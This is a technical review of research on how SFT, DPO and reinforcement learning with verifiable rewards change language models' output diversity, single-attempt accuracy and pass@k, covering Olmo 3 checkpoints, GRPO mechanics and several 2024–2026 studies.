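Karouzos and colleagues compared the training stages using checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They tested the base model, three Think models (one each after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), three Instruct models (which answer without written reasoning) and six "RL-Zero" models (which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning). The 15 tasks range from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 samples per prompt,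 removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table gives the average change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened during SFT. The SFT responses came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that imitates a narrow set of responses produces less varied ones.

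The figure of −38 for Instruct is a net change. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so diversity first fell by 62 points and then recovered by 24. The new examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, so SFT can restore diversity as well as reduce it.

DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left to lose. When a model's responses are already similar, the preferred and rejected responses in a pair are much alike, so DPO has little difference to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity (37%) than of Think's (11%). The preference data differed too. Instruct's 260,000 pairs included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, whereas Think's 200,000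 did not. The study shows that DPO's effect depends on the model and data, but it can't separate the two.

The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they improved less. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time.

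On some tasks, responses became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its Sentence-BERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, the 16 responses contained the equivalent of about 3.4 different meanings for the base model and 1.8 for the final models. The Think line's largest losses of diversity, close to 80%, were on questions about contested values and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

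The team also tested whether written reasoning causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points and diversity stayed at about 0.05. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that no task regained diversity, but their own summarization scores contradict the second claim. When the final Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning first, the diversity of its summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so the recovered diversity probably had little value.

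### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually look less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. On tasks with a verifier, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity across all 16 answers and again across only the correct ones. If the second measure also falls, the model's correct answers have become less varied, so the loss of diversity is not just due to fewer mistakes.

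The next table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column shows the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. IFEval tests whether responses follow explicit formatting constraints, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
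| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On most of these tasks, more than half of the lost variety was among correct answers. The paper's own summary gives broadly similar shares, except for MBPP, where it reports 38%. The HumanEval result deserves little weight because the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its correct answers come from a handful of easy ones. The same bias affects every row to a lesser degree, since a weaker model's correct answers come disproportionately from easier questions.

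This narrowing matters when someone wants several ways to phrase a request or several designs for a program, but not when they want the answer to a school mathematics problem, where the model can use the same method every time.

### What sixteen attempts add

The base model and the final Think model had a similar pass@16 on GSM8K. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, still below the 93% that Think achieved with a single answer. Voting raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

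Think had hardly any room to improve, because it was already right 93% of the time and its pass@16 was only slightly higher. Its tiny gain is therefore weak evidence for Karouzos and colleagues' explanation, which is that its answers are nearly identical. Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On MATH algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and one of the RL-Zero models both scored about 49% on a first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. It gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think, and its pass@16 was 79%, compared with 68%. Variety seems to help here, although answering without reasoning is unusual for a reasoning model.

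On HumanEval, the ranking of two tuned models reverses with repeated attempts. Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. By five attempts Instruct was ahead, and by 16 it led by 98.2% to 95.7%, a gap of about four problems out of 164. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of Think's solutions, but by their main measure, Think's answers on HumanEval were slightly more varied than Instruct's (0.117 against 0.093). Differences between solutions evidently help only if some of them fix the original mistake.

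On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model and from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think. Tuning didn't create this problem, since voting also hurt the base model, but it did reduce the chance that any of 16 samples was correct. This rate (pass@16) fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct.

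This was an exception, as the final models' pass@16 on the other tasks with a verifier was about the same as the base model's or higher. It rose from 50% to 60% (Think) and 63% (Instruct) on MATH geometry, and from 74% to about 90% on IFEval. Most of the improvement came during SFT, when the models learned from stronger models' responses. The low sampling temperature and the lack of training in replying in the expected form also put the base model at a disadvantage. Sixteen attempts is also far fewer than the hundreds at which base models overtake models trained with verifiable rewards.

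### Before and after DPO

Comparing a base model with the final model combines the effect of preference tuning with the effects of all the other training in between. Comparing the Olmo 3 checkpoints just before and after DPO isolates preference tuning better. The table gives first-attempt accuracy and pass@16 in percent. In CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short program will output.

| Task | Instruct, first attempt | Instruct, pass@16 | Think, first attempt | Think, pass@16 |
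|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra | 56.2 → 51.4 | 83.2 → 81.6 | 76.4 → 74.6 | 78.8 → 78.2 |
| MATH geometry | 26.5 → 23.0 | 61.0 → 54.9 | about 50 → 50.5 | 59.5 → 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 → 8.2 | 24.0 → 20.8 | 9.7 → 7.0 | 21.5 → 13.8 |
| IFEval | 78.7 → 78.7 | 90.6 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 74.9 | 90.9 → 86.7 |
| HumanEval | 63.4 → 73.3 | 96.3 → 97.0 | 86.7 → 86.5 | 95.7 → 95.1 |
| MBPP | 32.3 → 32.9 | 54.8 → 53.6 | 41.0 → 40.6 | 53.6 → 52.8 |
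| CRUXEval | 32.4 → 32.9 | 73.6 → 84.5 | 19.2 → 17.4 | 74.5 → 65.1 |

Pass@16 fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons, often by a point or less. With a few hundred problems per task, drops that small could easily be chance. DPO did not consistently trade single-attempt scores against pass@16. It usually lowered both slightly in the Think line, but both improved for Instruct on HumanEval. The losses may not carry over to larger models, since DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's average score on the AIME competition problems by more than four points.

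Instruct's result on CRUXEval is the closest example of trading consistency for a higher ceiling. First-attempt accuracy barely changed and majority-vote accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.0%, but pass@16 rose by 11 points. Yet the diversity of the answers, as measured by Sentence-BERT, fell by more than two-thirds, so that score is a poor substitute for measuring pass@k. This is one result among many, the benchmark overlaps with the training data, and the Think line moved the other way.

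*Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a method that trains a model on its own solutions and adds a DPO step to each round. With Flan-T5-Large, a small and now very old model, the first DPO step improved pass@1 only marginally but pass@10 significantly. The model also produced more usable solutions for the next round of training.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured reliability. Its models translate a question into logical formulas, run them through the Z3 solver and revise them over several turns. SFT trained the models to imitate successful attempts. DPO then trained them to prefer correct attempts with sound formal support over attempts that failed or had weak support. Across 7,254 problems, DPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass^4 from 89.2% to 91.7% and its pass@4 from 99.5% to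 99.8%. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the SFT model missed in all four attempts, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model missed.

A pass@4 so close to 100% can't say much about the ceiling, especially since many of the problems are multiple choice. Five harder benchmarks leave more room:

| 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
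| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |

DPO improved reliability without visibly lowering pass@4. But when Ganguly and colleagues used the same amount of computation for further SFT, reliability rose just as much. The gain therefore didn't depend on learning from preferences, although DPO may have been slightly better at preserving rarer solutions.

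These three studies are weak evidence for a general claim about preference tuning. None tests more than 16 attempts, and none isolates RLHF with a reward model trained on human judgments. Their preference pairs also differ from typical human feedback. Ganguly and colleagues built theirs from checked answers, and Olmo 3 Think's rest on the assumption that a large model's response is better than a small one's.

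### More usable outputs from the same number of samples

The best argument that preference tuning raises the ceiling comes from open-ended tasks. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is only useful among outputs of acceptable quality. Random characters, for example, are extremely varied but useless.

They gave models 108 programming prompts with no single right answer. Each prompt describes a kind of input, such as a list of four-number records, and asks for a function that does something with it. They drew 32 programs per prompt and ran them on a fixed set of inputs. A program is valid if it runs without errors and always returns a result. Two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same results on every input, even if their code differs. In its simplest form, "effective semantic diversity" is the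 number of valid programs, counting equivalent ones once, divided by the number of samples. The team also collected stories for 100 writing prompts and had a language model judge their quality and similarity.

By this measure, preference-tuned models beat both SFT and base models, on programs and on stories. Among valid programs alone, however, Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. They came out ahead overall because more of their programs worked. Suppose 8 of an SFT model's 32 programs run and all 8 are different, while 24 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but fall into only 12 distinct kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more, but it produces 12 distinct working programs instead of 8.

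The evidence for DPO alone is mixed. Its advantage over SFT was clearer on stories ($p = 0.001$) than on programs, where it was small enough to be chance ($p = 0.27$). The larger gains came from models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Those with an SFT counterpart in the comparison all belong to the Tulu 3 family, whose reinforcement learning used verifiers, so preference judgments can't account for all of the gains.

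For someone who wants ideas and has a budget of 32 samples, more usable outputs are a real improvement. Whether they amount to a higher ceiling depends on what happens with a larger budget. If a model produces a valid program with probability $v$, and the valid programs are spread evenly over $M$ distinct kinds, the expected number of kinds found in $n$ samples is

$$M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{v}{M}\right)^n\right].$$

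A hypothetical tuned model with $v = 0.9$ and $M = 20$ produces about 15 distinct valid programs in 32 samples, while a hypothetical SFT model with $v = 0.3$ and $M = 200$ produces about 9. The SFT model catches up between 60 and 70 samples, and by 100 it leads by about 28 to 20. Shypula and colleagues call for tests with more samples, in case some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

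Their measure counts any working program, whereas pass@k measures whether the model ever solves a particular problem. A model could produce more distinct working programs and still never produce the one a user needs. The tuned models also scored higher on this measure by producing valid outputs more consistently, so even this favorable case isn't a trade of consistency for a higher ceiling.

### Asking another model, or asking for another view

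A user who finds one model repetitive could sample from several, but that helps less if the models resemble one another. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that aligned models across many families and sizes produce very similar outputs. Shared training data is one plausible cause. Olmo 3 was trained on responses written by QwQ, DeepSeek and GPT models, and any other model trained on the same sources will pick up some of the same patterns. If models tend to give the same answers, sampling once from each of ten models provides fewer than ten independent attempts.

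Another remedy is to change the prompt. The loss of variety matters much less if the model would readily give a missing answer when a user asked for it.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models toward one side of a disagreement about values. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one of which might favor personal independence and the other the interests of the group. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of six such value dimensions. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

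Throughout training, the team tested the models with neutral prompts and with prompts that told them which value to follow. A question counted as steerable only if the model could choose either side when told to. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions when the prompt was neutral. With more training, they also became harder to steer and often chose the trained side regardless of the instructions. DPO and RLHF had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made steering harder. Free-form answers stayed steerable for longer, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

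When Dierking and colleagues asked these models which option expressed a given value, they usually got it wrong on the same questions where steering failed, so they weren't mainly refusing to follow instructions. The team then briefly trained the final Llama models, whose steerability was close to zero, to match options to values. Steerability on unseen questions rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Such a fast recovery suggests that the ability was still largely present but that ordinary prompts no longer brought it out. However, the training questions were worded much like the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

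The experiment applies far more one-sided pressure than a commercial model normally receives, since developers train on many goals at once. It shows that changing the prompt can fail to overcome a narrow default, but not how often this happens with today's models.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that keeps each perspective near a chosen frequency. The developer sets a target share $q(s)$ for each perspective $s$, and training penalizes the model for departing from it. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is proportional to

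$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ is its share under ordinary RLHF and $\alpha$ moves from 0 toward 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RLHF would produce a 98–2 split and the target is 50–50, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 88–12. The relative probabilities of responses within each perspective stay as they were under RLHF, so a minority view becomes more common without its worst versions gaining ground on its best. In two preliminary tests with a Llama 3 model, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the reward pushed the model toward one side of another.

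## What reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does to one attempt and to many

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually makes a model much better at solving a mathematics problem on a single attempt. When both models get hundreds of attempts, the trained model's success rate usually matches or falls below the base model's. Researchers mainly disagree about how many of the base model's successes that come only after many attempts are lucky guesses.

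The pattern appeared early. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, reported that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k. Both results make sense if training mostly increases how often the model gives right answers it could already produce. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer and 40% give one particular wrong answer. If training reverses those shares, the majority vote changes from wrong to right, but pass@64 stays at practically 100%.

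*DeepSeekMath* tested one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks. Yue and colleagues repeated the comparison across several model families, tasks and algorithms.

### From one attempt to a thousand

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT. The base models were Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For code and for problems with diagrams, the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

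The team sampled the models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and let most of them write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC23. The base models got the same prompts as the trained ones, with no worked examples. Without examples, base models often write badly formatted or meaningless text, so this choice probably lowers their single-attempt scores and makes their gains from more attempts look steeper.

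On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$. Models trained with two stronger recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, initially led by nearly 30% on AIME 2024, but their base models also passed them with more attempts. Results on code and visual problems followed the same pattern.

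The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

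Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition-level set. The table tracks the GRPO run's percentage scores on 821 unseen Omni-MATH problems and 500 MATH problems.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
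| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems.

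The other five algorithms gave similar results after 150 steps. Three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six algorithms did on MATH. So the general claim that base models have higher pass@$k$ at large $k$ does not hold for these short runs, at least up to 256 attempts.

On Omni-MATH, each of the six algorithms closed only 23% to 30% of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256. So even if the base model's ceiling were a hard limit, better training could still raise pass@1 substantially.

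Changing the settings did not remove the crossover. Sampling 32 responses per training prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its base. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's closed only a little of the gap with the base model, so lower randomness is only part of the explanation.

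### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR finds no new reasoning and only makes the base model's own solutions more likely. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y|x) = P(y|x)^{-1/T},$$

where $P(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole response $y$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in it. They took two AIME problems, collected 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from its trained version, and measured the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's responses scored about as low as the base model's own most typical ones.

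This evidence is weak, partly because it rests on only two problems and partly because perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose the base model gives three tokens in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand each. Those three tokens raise the perplexity by only about 2%, but the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing all three.

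Trained models seem to differ from their base models at only a few points in a solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the base version of Qwen3-4B wrote most of each solution and the trained version supplied under 5% of the tokens. On four years of AIME problems, this mixture achieved 85% to 100% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B, the mixture also had a higher pass@256 than either model alone. The base model could evidently write most of a solution but often chose the wrong next step.

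Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k stayed well above its base model's throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns while RLVR can't. The contrast is real, but the distilled model had help that the RLVR model never gets, because a teacher can demonstrate solutions the student would never have found, while RLVR can only reinforce solutions the student samples itself.

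### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to pass@k is that it counts correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right answer this way. The risk is serious on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

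Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both its final answer and its written reasoning (its "chain of thought") are correct. It is otherwise calculated the same way as pass@k.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained with DAPO. Judged by final answers alone, the base model caught up with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 through 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized its answers.

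The advantage was much less clear on MATH and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, prepared the model poorly for Minerva's physics questions. That may be true, but the base model still did better on Minerva, so the training was a loss for anyone who wanted physics answers.

They also offer a theory of why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of samples with sound reasoning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. For a large group, the expected result is

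$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning and }\ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound reasoning.}$$

If $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.3$, sound reasoning scores about $+1.0$ on average and unsound reasoning about $-0.43$. Training therefore favors sound reasoning whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

The argument explains why reasoning improves on training problems, but it is equally consistent with Yue and colleagues' account, because training can raise $p_c$ only if the model already produces some sound solutions. Training also stalls once every sampled answer is right, because the rewards no longer differ. In a 2026 revision, Wen and colleagues report that after 400 steps the model almost always answered most training questions correctly, but on the median question only about 70% of those correct answers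 had correct reasoning.

The AIME result depends heavily on the judge. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so the team used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each one several times. Because its verdicts sometimes conflicted, the team reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if one, most or all of its verdicts were favorable. The AIME gap remained even under the strictest rule. The team also read cases where the judge had rejected every correct answer to a problem, and agreed with its objections.

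Even so, occasional errors by the judge would affect the two models differently. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions, a problem with one sound solution has a 30% chance of counting as unsolved, while a problem with 20 has almost no chance. The base model produces sound solutions less often, so wrongful rejections lower its score more. Wrongful acceptances raise its score more, because it produces more lucky answers that the judge could accept.

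Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, they took the questions that each model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed the questions that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, they found correct reasoning from the base model on 5 of 6 and from the trained model on 4 of 6.

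These samples are small, and the human readers may have been more lenient than the automatic judge. One AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The method is right and the errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. Whether the problem counts as solved depends on how strictly one defines correct reasoning.

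Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base model's success on AIME after many attempts. They explain far less on GSM8K, going by the hand checks, and almost nothing on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

On code, the two teams got different results. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook two trained models on LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which began as a distilled model, and found that it beat its starting model on most versions of the same benchmark at up to 1,024 attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead, and its lead at large $k$ came only from medium and hard problems. Guessing can't explain the disagreement, so the training recipe and starting model must matter.

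### How much of the gain is formatting?

A model can fail a problem by reasoning badly or by writing the right answer in a form the verifier doesn't accept. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small starting model. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker.

Du and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which respond to something recognizable. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and all its checkpoints so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The features that reinforcement learning strengthened the most were ones that responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. They then added those features to the starting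 model's activity without training it further.

| Model | Right answer, required format | Right answer, any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled on the measure that training rewarded, but the share of right answers in any format rose by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. Adding the features by hand did at least as well as training. Another 2,000 training steps raised the share of right answers in any format from about 30% to 41%.

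Formatting alone can produce a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k. A model that always finds the right answer but uses the required format only 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. Formatting may explain some of the base models' recovery in other studies and some of the gains from RLVR.

Adding worked examples to the prompt gives a rough idea of how much of the gain comes from formatting and other easily prompted habits. In another of Du and colleagues' tests, examples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH problems, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. These habits may therefore explain nearly all of the gain on easy problems, but not on hard ones.

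Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. This supports the idea that training made existing solutions more likely, but these problems were not hard for the base model, which already solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average and solved 78% of them within eight attempts.

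### Problems the base model almost never solves

Harder problems are a better test of whether training adds anything new. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorts 156 chip-design coding problems by how often a model solved them before reinforcement learning. The model improved most on problems it had initially solved less than 20% of the time, but it never solved 10 of the problems, either before or after training.

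A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it very rarely, and only a larger sample can show this. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three evaluations of the same untrained model, with 128 samples per problem, in which between 21 and 25 problems had no correct answer. When the samples from eleven evaluations were pooled, giving 1,408 per problem, only 10 problems had no correct answer. The model could therefore already solve more than half of the problems that had seemed impossible, and a study using 128 samples could have mistaken success on some of them after training for a new ability.

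A model also doesn't always learn from its rare successes. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* reports that a substantial fraction of hard problems stay unsolved even though the model sometimes answers them correctly during training and gets the reward. Sharpening is therefore not fully dependable, because reinforcement learning doesn't strengthen every correct solution it finds.

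Losses and gains can also occur in the same run. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained models only on hard problems and found that overall pass@128 still fell in long runs, mainly because the models forgot how to solve problems they could solve before. But pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model had never solved.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@1024 on some tasks and raised it on others. They trained two newer models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B, which was already instruction-tuned, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 again rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task where the base model seldom succeeds, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

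Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose while its pass@1 fell, so training on mathematics, not on BoxNet, raised its ceiling but made a single attempt less likely to succeed. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics data reversed the direction of the change in its pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies, such as exhaustive search or algebra, that Qwen used before and after training on 240 questions with 16 responses each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

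### The models and benchmarks behind the evidence

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, which respond unusually well to reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes experiments in which those models gained 15 to 20 points or more on MATH from random rewards. Such rewards don't indicate which solutions are correct, so the improvement must come from abilities or habits the models acquired in pretraining. Results from Qwen 2.5 may therefore make RLVR look more like pure sharpening than it is in other models. Yue and colleagues' Llama results and Cheng and colleagues' Gemma results only partly address this concern.

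The choice of benchmark can also determine the result. *MATH-Beyond* reports that open base models already solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, a trained model has almost no room to beat its base model on these tests, though it can still do worse. The declines on Minerva and Omni-MATH are more informative because the base models scored well below 100% there. *MATH-Beyond* offers a set of problems chosen because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail them even with many attempts.

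Nearly all the models in these studies have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that common shortcuts in such experiments encourage sharpening: narrow training data, a limit of less than about 8,000 tokens per response, and a reward of only 0 or 1. Under these conditions, a model can earn more reward without learning to solve anything new. Frontier developers train larger models for longer and on a wider range of tasks, so their models may not show losses of the same size.

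The problems are also nearly all single-turn, so the model writes one reply and gets no feedback until the verifier marks it. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities the base model lacks, and some later experiments with each have raised pass@k.

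## Why success over many attempts can fall while accuracy rises

Most explanations of the falling pass@k combine two facts about RLVR. First, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts seldom contributes to training, because the model writes only a handful of responses to it at a time and usually all of them are wrong. Second, the model's success rate on that problem changes anyway, because training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that the model uses for every problem.

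### One GRPO update

GRPO takes a training problem and has the model write a group of $G$ responses, often eight. The verifier gives each response a reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group. In the form that *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) uses, this "advantage" is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

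where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and the denominator is the standard deviation of its rewards. For a group of eight, the values are:

| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Next, GRPO adjusts the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the response. GRPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

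$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

The clipping keeps each step small. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a correct response more than 20% above its previous value brings no further benefit. The model then writes its next responses with the updated weights, so the responses it can learn from depend on what it now tends to write.

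When all eight responses are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Such a group changes the weights only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

### Rare solutions seldom appear in a group

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time for a problem with a 10% success rate, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%.

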